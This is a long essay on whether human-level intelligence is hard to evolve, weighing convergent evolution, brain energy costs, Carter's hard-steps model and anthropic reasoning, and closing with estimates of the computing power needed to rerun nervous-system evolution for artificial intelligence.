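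The biologist Ernst Mayr estimated in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996) that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth. Only one of them founded a civilisation, whereas eyes evolved dozens of times.

Sagan, an astronomer, replied that Mayr's figure is useful only if Earth is a fair sample of inhabited planets. But if it is, Earth's history counts against Mayr, because a technological species evolved on the one inhabited planet we know, with billions of years left before the Sun dies. The figure also exaggerates the number of independent chances for intelligence to evolve. Most of those species were microbes, plants, fungi or insects, which were nowhere near evolving a large brain, and closely related species share most of their history.

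Another of Mayr's examples counts against his argument, because it shows that an achievement can be rare even when the ability behind it is common. He counted at least twenty civilisations in the last 10,000 years, only one of which developed radio, but that does not mean the Maya or the Sumerians had less capable brains.

Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, criticised the fossil evidence for a general trend towards intelligence. The evidence uses the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain of a typical mammal of the same weight. In one common version, with both masses in grams,

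EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A person who weighs 65 kg and has a 1,350 g brain has an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 7, while the average mammal has an EQ of 1. The EQ of our ancestors rose over time, but Lineweaver points out that any trait chosen because it is extreme today will show such a trend. For example, a chart of elephants' ancestors would show noses getting longer. Outside the lineage that led to people, he found that most groups had stayed at about the same EQ. The exceptions were birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores.

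He adds that if human-like intelligence were so useful, animals on separate continents should have evolved it independently. Australia was isolated for more than 30 million years, and no marsupial came close.

### Clever animals on distant branches

The case against rarity rests on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. Its best-known advocate, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET. So where is he?* that intelligence would be "almost guaranteed" on any planet like Earth. The table shows how long ago some clever animals last shared an ancestor with people.

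| Animal | Last shared ancestor, million years ago | Example of intelligent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | 550 to 600 | Carries coconut shells to shelter in later |
| Raven | about 310 | Keeps a tool for a task hours away |
| Elephant | about 100 | Waits for a partner when a task takes two |
| Chimpanzee | 6 to 8 | Prepares sticks to fish for termites |

The ancestor we share with octopuses may have looked like a slug, so octopuses must have evolved their problem-solving separately. Elephants are weaker evidence of separate evolution, because the ancestor we share with them already had a mammal's brain.

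Some of the behaviour is impressive. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a box with a stone tool and then took the box away. When they later offered the birds several objects, the ravens usually chose the tool and kept it, even if the box didn't return until the next day. Critics replied that the birds may just have learned to value an object that had earned them food. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues gave pairs of elephants a tray of food that moved only if both pulled a rope at once. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive.

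Conway Morris also rejects the idea that people owe their existence to a chance asteroid impact. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued that the history of life would turn out quite differently if we could replay it from the Cambrian. Conway Morris (2022), in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, replies that mammals were already diversifying before the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a cooling climate would eventually have favoured them anyway. He thinks the extinction brought events forward by about 50 million years. Nobody can replay evolution to test this, so it is a reasonable conjecture at best.

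The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Does evolutionary convergence prove God?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), objects that human intelligence evolved only once, like feathers or the elephant's trunk, and that religious faith lies behind the claim that it was inevitable. Conway Morris writes openly as a Christian, but his motives don't affect the evidence about octopuses. He also partly agrees with Coyne, since he thinks that the mental gulf between people and other animals is real and that many experiments have exaggerated how human-like animals are. Both could accept that flexible problem-solving evolved several times and technology once. Octopuses and ravens are good evidence for the first claim, but they don't show that anything like a person was bound to evolve.

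### How independently bird brains evolved

Birds offer the most detailed test of convergence, because biologists can compare their brains with ours cell by cell. The upper part of the forebrain is called the pallium. In mammals, much of it forms the neocortex, a sheet with six layers, while in birds most of it consists of clumps of neurons without such layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), anatomists a century ago concluded from this that birds acted mainly on reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the clumps are wired together much like the layers of the neocortex, and he proposed that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from a common ancestor. Others objected that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo.

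Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 support a largely independent origin. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues traced when and where the neurons of certain sensory circuits form in chick, gecko and mouse embryos. The circuits do similar work in adults, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions, and the neurons that excite others follow different genetic programs from early on. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* presents this as evidence that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately.

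*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cell types in the pallium of chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds and the other animals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons. Excitatory neurons are similar across species in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but have diverged in most other parts of the pallium. Even there, some bird neurons resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

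So birds and mammals inherited many of the same parts but assembled them into complex circuits separately. The inheritance may be older and larger than biologists used to think. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* describes evidence that the basic connections and functions of the neocortex go back to the earliest vertebrates. The 2025 work studied sensory circuits, so it doesn't directly show whether the circuits a raven uses to plan evolved independently of ours.

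### Shared genes, dead ends and the first species to arrive

Lineweaver thinks shared ancestry undermines most claims of convergence. Animals that evolved eyes "independently" did so in roughly the last 500 million years, after about 3.5 billion years of common history. Their lineages were therefore separate for only about 12% of their history, and began with the same light-sensitive proteins and much the same genetic machinery. He makes the same argument about dolphins and people, whose common ancestor already had a head and a small brain.

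This is a serious objection to predictions about aliens, who would share none of that history, but it gives less support to the slow-evolution argument. If a common inheritance made it easy for several lineages to become clever, the difficult part may have been evolving neurons, heads and simple brains, rather than going from a simple brain to a clever one.

Animals may also become clever without coming close to developing technology. Lineweaver notes that dolphins have had large brains for some 20 million years without building anything. They have no hands and can't light a fire under water. Most octopuses live only a year or two and die before they could teach their young. Their bodies and ways of life may be the only things holding these animals back, but it is equally possible that their brains could never have reached the human level. We can't tell from the fossil record which explanation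 is right.

A trait can also look rarer than it is. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, distinguish three reasons why a trait might seem to have evolved only once: it was improbable, the first lineage to evolve it stopped others from doing so, or other lineages evolved it but died out without leaving evidence. They suggest that people may have blocked other lineages by taking over the niche and driving their rivals to extinction, possibly including the Neanderthals.

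The ladder explanation works for close relatives in the recent past. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and even Conway Morris puts them on our side of the mental gulf. But they came from the same large-brained ancestor as *Homo sapiens*, so they hardly count as a second origin. The explanation also tells us why we shouldn't expect a second technological species to arise now, but it can't account for the hundreds of millions of years before people existed, when there was no such species to block another.

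Evidence of ancient microbes could more plausibly have been lost than evidence of large-brained animals, because skulls fossilise and record brain size. Mills and colleagues argue that even an industrial civilisation might leave traces that geologists would struggle to recognise after many millions of years. But nobody has found any sign of one, and its builders would have needed ancestors whose brains grew larger over generations.

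### Why brains mostly stayed small

Mayr suggested that high intelligence is rare either because natural selection seldom favours it or because it is extraordinarily hard to acquire. The slow-evolution argument depends on the second explanation. If selection rarely favoured intelligence, the hundreds of millions of years that passed without it are only weak evidence of how hard it was to produce.

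Brains use a lot of energy, so greater intelligence seldom comes without drawbacks. This limits Sagan's claim that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". According to figures that Klotz cites, the human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. The share reaches about two-thirds at the age of four or five, when the body grows slowly. Large brains also take time to grow and train. Chimpanzees in the wild typically first give birth at about 14, while women in hunter-gatherer societies do so at about 19. If 3% of young adults died each year, 14% would die during those five extra years, before having any children.

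A more versatile animal doesn't always win either. In Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist William Calvin describes chimpanzees in Uganda that arrive at fruit trees to find them already stripped by monkeys. The chimpanzees have brains twice as large as the monkeys' and can turn to other food, but competition from these specialists still keeps the chimpanzees' numbers down.

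In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies, a small fish, for either large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations the two groups' brains differed by about 9%, and large-brained females did better at learning to tell quantities apart. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood. Guppies evidently had plenty of inherited variation in brain size, so these drawbacks are a better explanation for why their brains had stayed small than any difficulty in evolving larger ones. Human intelligence is far beyond that of these guppies, though, and the later steps towards it may have been harder.

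### The last six million years

Our ancestors' brains grew little for more than half the time since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. They then roughly tripled in size, from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, in about 2.5 million years. Calvin connects this growth with the ice ages, when forests could vanish within decades and an animal that could live in several ways had an advantage over specialists.

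Tripling brain size in 2.5 million years is fast by the standards of the fossil record. But at 25 years per generation, the average increase is about 0.001% per generation, thousands of times slower than the change in the guppies. Averages over such long periods hide pauses and reversals, so selection may sometimes have acted much faster. Still, the comparison suggests that even during this burst, something other than a shortage of variation limited brain size, most likely the demands of growing and maintaining a larger brain.

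How large the last step was depends on what changed, and there are three main explanations.

#### A larger primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kg. Primate brains pack neurons far more densely. The table gives estimates for the cerebral cortex, or for the whole pallium in the raven.

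| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Raven | 1.2 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 6 to 7 billion |
| Gorilla | about 9 billion |
| Person | 16 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion |

On this account, the last step was small. Evolution had already produced an efficient way to build a brain, and our ancestors acquired two or three times as much cortex of the same kind. Herculano-Houzel thinks that cooking made this possible, because an ape with a brain like ours would have needed to eat raw food for more than nine hours a day. However, the earliest good evidence of controlled fire dates from long after the expansion began.

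Pilot whales appear to have many more cortical neurons than people, which is evidence against the view that the number of neurons alone is enough for human-level intelligence. Other researchers counted the whale's neurons by a different method, so the comparison is uncertain, but the gap is large. Either whales are much more intelligent than they seem, or intelligence also depends on how neurons are connected and what kind of body they control.

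#### A new faculty

Calvin argues that the decisive addition was syntax, the rules for combining words, and that more of the same brain would not have been enough. A chimpanzee has about three dozen calls, each with its own meaning. English has about as many basic sounds. These mean nothing alone, but 36 sounds can form 46,656 different strings of three. Syntax then lets people combine words into new sentences. Calvin thinks people use the same ability to string actions into plans.

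Calvin proposes that syntax began as a by-product of throwing. A throw is too quick to correct once it has started, so the brain has to plan the whole sequence of movements in advance. Doubling the distance to the target makes the time window for an accurate release eight times shorter. Selection for accurate throwing could have improved a general ability to plan sequences, which speech then used. As evidence, Calvin notes that stroke patients with language problems often also have trouble with unfamiliar hand movements. But a stroke can damage two neighbouring systems at once, so this doesn't show that language and hand movements depend on the same one.

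If Calvin is right, the last step had large effects but was perhaps a small biological change, since it reused machinery that had evolved for something else. Of the possible explanations, a new faculty helps the sceptic most, because engineers might not know what it is or how to build it. But syntax is a poor candidate for a faculty that AI lacks, since language models already write grammatical sentences.

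#### Accumulated culture

In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that the last six million years of human evolution were too short for natural selection to have created human skills in language, mathematics and technology one by one. He proposed that selection produced one change, a new ability to understand other people's intentions and learn from them. In his account, the skills then developed through culture, as each generation improved on what it had learned from the last.

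In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. Having human experimenters may have helped the children, but that wouldn't explain why the children's advantage was so much smaller on physical problems.

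The anthropologist Joseph Henrich showed in 2004 how a small difference in learning could have large effects. In his model, everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread *β*, and a few turn out better than the original. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by approximately

Δz = *β*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*

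In a group of 1,000, the term in brackets is about 7.5. If *α* is 8 times *β*, the group gradually loses the skill. If slightly better copying reduces *α* to 7 times *β*, the skill improves from one generation to the next. The real process is messier, but the model shows how a modest biological change could take a species past a threshold, after which it advances rapidly without its brain growing further.

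The archaeological record fits this reasonably well. *Homo sapiens* had existed for more than 200,000 years by the time of the 77,000-year-old symbolic objects that Klotz cites, and writing is far more recent. Brains didn't grow noticeably over that period. On the cultural account, the last biological step was small, and much of the apparent gap between people and apes consists of things people learned from each other.

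Culture can't fully explain human intelligence, because a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't develop it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their infant son for nine months. She learned to respond to dozens of spoken phrases but never said a word. Children inherit something that lets them make far more use of human culture than Gua could, and that inherited difference had at most about eight million years to evolve.

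## Whether late arrival shows that something is hard to evolve

Human-level intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through the period in which Earth can support complex life. Premise 3 of the slow-evolution argument treats a late and apparently unrepeated arrival like this as a sign that something is hard to evolve. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* compares this reasoning to giving crows puzzles of unknown difficulty and seeing how quickly they solve them. That method works if the researcher also watches the crows that fail, but nobody has observed the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

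### Why our own existence is weak evidence

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied where returning aircraft had bullet holes and advised putting armour where they had none, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* uses this case to introduce a stranger bias, in which the evidence depends on whether there is an observer at all. If intelligent life fails to evolve on a planet, nobody is there to record that it failed.

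Shulman and Bostrom imagine two worlds. In one, which they call Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and something like people evolves on most planets with life. In the other, Hard Intelligence, there is no smooth path, and something like people evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Scientists in either world will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so they don't seem able to tell from this alone which world they live in.

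Unlike human intelligence, sonar didn't have to evolve for people to exist. As Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, people could have existed without bats, so they would probably not see sonar on Earth if it were very hard to evolve. Suppose we think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. People could also have existed without octopuses and crows, so these are useful evidence too.

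### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the date at which people appeared is evidence that intelligence is rare. He compared the time *T* for which a planet can support life with the average time *τ* that intelligence would take to evolve there if nothing cut the process short. There are three possibilities:

- *τ* is much shorter than *T*. Intelligence should then have appeared when Earth was young, but it did not.
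- *τ* is about the same as *T*. This would be a coincidence, because *τ* depends on biology and *T* depends mostly on how the Sun burns its fuel.
- *τ* is much longer than *T*. Intelligence then almost never evolves in time, but where it does, it has to appear before *T* runs out, and it will probably appear fairly late.

Carter chose the third. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) compares the length of a year with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides to show how unusual it is for unrelated timescales to match. Only 38, or 1.3%, are within a factor of ten of a year. That percentage doesn't apply to evolution, because nobody knows the range of possible evolutionary timescales, but the comparison makes Carter's suspicion of coincidences reasonable.

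His case against the first possibility is weaker. He wrote that it was hard to think of any reason for intelligence to have arrived much later than its natural time, but geologists have since offered several.

### Hard steps

Carter suggested that intelligence took so long to evolve because it depended on a few hard steps, each expected to take longer than the time available on the planet. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), his candidates for these steps were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

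The mathematics is simple. If a step has a small, constant chance *λ* of happening each year, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is about *λt*. If *n* such steps have to happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened is about

P(*t*) = *λ*₁*λ*₂…*λₙ* × *tⁿ*/*n*!

With seven steps, doubling the time makes success 2⁷, or 128, times as likely. Now consider only the planets that finish before time *T*. The proportion of them that have finished by an earlier time *t* is P(*t*)/P(*T*), and everything except the times cancels:

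P(finished by *t*, given success by *T*) = (*t*/*T*)*ⁿ*

The *λ*s no longer appear, so the dates of the steps on successful planets don't depend on how hard the steps were. The dates are distributed like *n* points chosen at random on a timeline of length *T*. The average gap between steps is *T*/(*n* + 1), and so is the average time left after the last step.

Hanson (1998) drew out this result in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, and Shulman and Bostrom quote his illustration. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In a typical success, the times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks take clearly less time than the others, but the three hard ones take about the same time. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take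 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt, because we never hear about the attempts that ran past the hour.

The dates do contain information about the number of hard steps. If Earth has used 4.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, then *T* is 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing at least this early is

(4.5/5.6)⁷ ≈ 0.216

or a little over 21%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of steps.

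| Hard steps | Average time left after the last one | Chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 billion years | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 42% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21.6% |
| 12 | 0.4 billion years | 7% |
| 20 | 0.3 billion years | 1% |

If our evolution had required a hundred hard steps, the chance of our appearing when we did would be about 3 in 10 billion. Carter originally allowed only one or two, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for about as long as the Sun keeps burning steadily, another five billion years or so. Using the shorter estimates of habitability that are now standard, Watson (2008) gave four as the best guess, and Carter raised his number to five or six.

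One difficulty for the model is that we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf. Most stars are red dwarfs, which can last a trillion years. If a planet has 200 times as long to complete two hard steps, its chance of success is 200², or 40,000, times as high, and more steps make the ratio larger. So the model implies that something else makes planets around red dwarfs very bad places for complex life, which astronomers may be able to check.

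### The six million years since the chimpanzee split

The same reasoning limits how much luck the last stretch of human evolution can have needed. Suppose there were seven hard steps and our ancestors have just completed the last one. The other six are then spread at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell within the past six million years is

1 − (1 − 6/4,500)⁶ ≈ 0.008

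or 0.8%. So it is very unlikely that two or more hard steps separate people from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. The bound gets weaker over longer periods. The chance is about 8% for the 60 million years since the first primates and more than half for the 540 million since the Cambrian.

This rules out one version of the sceptic's view, that human minds resulted from a long series of unlikely breakthroughs after the split. If larger brains, language and a talent for learning from others all contributed, at most one of them was a hard step, and evolution could be expected to produce the others in the time available. There may have been no hard step in this period. If so, Shulman suggests, AI might go from chimpanzee level to human level with little warning.

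But a single step could still have been extraordinarily hard. The fact that it happened within six million years doesn't show how hard it was, just as a quarter of an hour spent on a lock doesn't show whether the lock takes ten hours or a million years to open on average. "Hard" here also means only hard for evolution, so a change that evolution reliably makes in five million years counts as easy, even if engineers would find it very difficult.

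The bound also assumes that steps are permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, instead let disasters undo a step. A lineage that waits a long time for its next step is then more likely to lose the previous one, so the successful histories tend to be those that completed the steps quickly. Hard steps could therefore be closer together in time than Carter's model implies. Shulman and Bostrom had also noticed this problem, but thought that at plausible rates of catastrophe it would matter much less than it first seems.

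### Two ways to reason from the fact that we exist

So far I have assumed that we can't infer anything from our existence about how often intelligence evolves. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss.

God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads?

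Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers in your reference class, meaning observers of the relevant kind. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since in both cases everybody wakes up in a room. After you see it, heads is much more likely, because everyone gets a low number after heads but only 1% do after tails. The probability of heads is

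1/(1 + 0.01) = 100/101

or about 99%.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. A low number is 100 times as likely after heads as after tails, so the two effects cancel and you end up at 50% for each outcome.

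SSA and SIA lead to enormously different conclusions about how hard intelligence is to evolve. If the reference class is civilisations that evolved, every member comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, whether success is common or rare. Under SSA, our existence is therefore no evidence either way, and we have to rely on dates and on animals outside our own line of descent. Under SIA, the odds of Non-hard Intelligence are multiplied by roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one.

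Our late arrival weakens this slightly. If intelligence were so easy to evolve that it always arose early in a planet's history, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. SIA therefore favours a moderate difficulty, at which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years.

Shulman gives an example that makes SIA attractive. A radio station tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory on heads, or 100 on tails. If your phone rings, tails is the better guess. But the analogy between existing and getting a call is doubtful. People in the directory exist even if they aren't called, so they can notice that the phone hasn't rung, whereas someone who is never created isn't there to notice anything.

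SIA also has consequences that many people can't accept. If you give any nonzero probability to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1 before you consider any astronomical evidence. Defenders can reply that infinities cause trouble for most theories of probability, but the finite case is nearly as bad, because SIA can make a bizarre theory probable just because it postulates enough observers.

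SSA has its own problems. Its answers depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If the class in God's Coin Toss contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the room number stops being evidence and the probability of heads goes back to 50%. SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If we are typical of everyone who will ever live, we are probably near the middle, so perhaps another 100 billion are still to come. Sandberg calculates that with a population of nine billion and lifespans of 100 years, those births would take about 1,100 years. Many people doubt that counting births can show how long humanity will last.

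Some critics reject Carter's starting point without adopting SIA. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) recounts an objection by Whitmire about the origin of life. Carter's reasoning gives life on Earth a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or not, because we already know that it started. Whitmire replies that even when evidence is already known, scientists should judge a theory by how strongly it would have predicted that evidence beforehand. On that view, our existence favours theories on which life starts easily.

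I don't think any of these positions is secure enough to settle the matter. Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not very hard to evolve, while under SSA the evidence is mixed and perhaps moderately supports the claim.

### A calculation that makes intelligence very rare

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a full Bayesian calculation. They chose four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language) and asked how hard each was, rather than assuming that the steps were hard and asking how many there were.

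They began by assuming almost nothing about the average waiting time for each transition, which could be anything from about five minutes to ten billion billion years, with every factor of ten equally likely. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record and corrected for the fact that only planets where every transition happens in time have anyone to do the calculation. The table gives the results for three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), grouping the possible waiting times by the chance they imply that a planet like Earth produces intelligence before it becomes uninhabitable.

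| Chance of intelligence evolving in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10¹² | 24% | 6% |
| 1 in 10¹² to 1 in 10²⁴ | 33% | 24% |
| Less than 1 in 10²⁴ | 16% | 70% |

There are very roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, so the last row means that we are probably alone in it.

The dates are strong evidence against fast transitions. If complex cells took two billion years to appear, their average waiting time was almost certainly not a million years. But the dates can't rule out slow transitions, however slow, because of the same cancellation that hides the difficulty of Hanson's locks. As the assumed waiting times grow towards infinity, the probability of seeing our dates, given that we are here to see them, levels off above zero.

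The final probability of astronomically long waits therefore depends on the probability they were given at the start. Nearly two-fifths of the starting range for each transition consists of waits longer than Earth will last. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on this range and calculate how it would have to change to avoid that conclusion. With three transitions, every waiting time would have to be capped at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider such a cap unreasonably strict.

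Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have a point about the origin of life, since nobody knows how it happened. Whether they are also right about intelligence depends on how brains improved. If language needed, say, 50 genetic changes that were all useless until they came together, the right combination would have to arise by chance from 2⁵⁰ possibilities, or about a million billion. They take this possibility seriously and cite linguists who think language arose suddenly. But if each change helped a little by itself, natural selection could collect them one at a time, and a cap of 40 billion years would be generous. The evidence that brains grew over two million years or more fits gradual selection better, although brain size is only indirect evidence about language.

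The calculation also covers much more than the human step. In the three-transition version, the wait for intelligence begins with complex cells, about 1.8 billion years ago, so it includes the origin of animals, nerves and brains. A very low rate for the whole period could be due to any part of it, including parts that matter little to someone writing software.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues think that Carter too quickly dismissed the first of his three possibilities, that intelligence is likely to evolve in much less time than a planet has. Even then, intelligence might arrive late if the planet couldn't support it earlier.

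The main example Mills and colleagues give is oxygen. Earth's air had almost none until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthesis began to accumulate. Complex cells and animals both need some oxygen, so neither could have evolved in roughly the first half of Earth's history. People need far more, and Mills and colleagues put the minimum at 53% to 59% of today's level, based on the highest places where people live permanently. An open fire needs about 88% of today's level to keep burning. Oxygen did not reliably reach such levels until 400 to 420 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history so far had passed.

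Whether people arrived late depends on the starting point. If the window for human-level intelligence opened 400 million years ago and closes in 1.1 billion years, we arrived after only 27% of it. With one hard step since the window opened, the chance of arriving this early is 27%. With two it is 7%, and with three about 2%. By this measure, people are not late, and a long series of hard steps among land animals is unlikely.

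Mills and colleagues also doubt that each of the usual candidates for hard steps happened only once. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the machinery for photosynthesis by swallowing a bacterium just once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with half a million species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis this way twice.

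However, they don't claim to have refuted the hard-step model. The five most popular candidates (life, photosynthesis that makes oxygen, complex cells, animals and people) are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps that differ by no more than a factor of two or three, as the model predicts. Their explanation also works only if oxygen was likely to rise. In some models, it was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, but if the rise needed unusual geology, the evolution of people still depended on luck, in the planet's geology rather than in biology. Observations of other planets could help decide, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

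Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested the oxygen explanation in their own model. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose, which they dated to 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve before land vertebrates did. Fast transitions became much more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on rates so slow that intelligence would have less than one chance in 10¹² of evolving. The two groups disagree less about the geology than about what to assume when the dates don't settle the question. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think chance is the simplest explanation for several long waits, while Mills and colleagues think a planet that changed slowly explains them as well.

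Which explanation is right matters a great deal for the slow-evolution argument. If minds evolved late because oxygen levels had to rise first, the delay doesn't measure how hard a mind is to design, and engineers wouldn't face the same delay.

### How much difficulty the dates support

The late arrival of intelligence like ours is good evidence against the extreme view that it evolves very easily once there is life. If it did, and nothing in the environment held it back, it would probably have appeared early, perhaps in the first 1% of Earth's habitable period. Instead, it took about four billion years. Low oxygen levels account for most of that delay, but not for the last 400 million years.

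Premise 3 also doesn't hold as a general rule. Something can arrive late because it was improbable, because it had to wait for the right conditions, or because selection rarely favoured it. Even if we knew there had been a hard step, we couldn't infer from its date how hard it was. The step might also have been the genetic code or the complex cell, and nobody needs to reinvent either to build a computer.

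The possibility that should worry optimists most is one that the dates wouldn't reveal. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most living planets, but nearly all of them might be of a kind that can't be scaled up to human level. If the first kind to appear fills the available niches and keeps out later rivals, those planets never produce intelligence. The few that happened to start with the right kind go on to produce it at an ordinary pace. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this sort of luck can't be detected with the hard-step model. Clever crows and octopuses don't rule it out either, because they inherited their neurons from the same worm-like ancestor as people did. If this is what happened, though, every animal brain now has the lucky design, so engineers can study it without needing the same luck.

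## Whether engineers must repeat the work that evolution did

Even if evolution produces intelligence fairly reliably, a sceptic can still point out that it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to produce human minds. If premise 4 of the slow-evolution argument is right, engineers face a task of roughly the same size.

Premise 4 is easiest to test as a claim about search. Evolution searched through designs by selecting those that reproduced, and engineers search by selecting those that do well on their tests. The premise holds if the two searches need a similar amount of work, but it fails if engineers can search much more efficiently or if most of evolution's work had nothing to do with intelligence.

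### How much computing a rerun would take

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They left out the evolution of cells and metabolism, which engineers don't need to reinvent because computers run on electricity. They also counted neurons instead of animals, because testing each creature takes the most computation in artificial evolution, and here that means simulating its brain while it grows, learns and acts.

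About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, together they would have 10²⁴. This is generous, since many insects have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. People hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

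The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations (additions or multiplications) for each second of the neuron's life. A realistic model of its electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million, and the most detailed models need about 10¹⁰. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units might need only one operation per neuron. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer also has to run a billion times faster than life did:

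10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. They may have subtracted the reduction from using the least computationally demanding models twice. The error makes little difference to their conclusion that the necessary computing power was far out of reach. The fastest computer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, reaching 10³¹ would take 100 years and reaching 10³⁴ would take 120.

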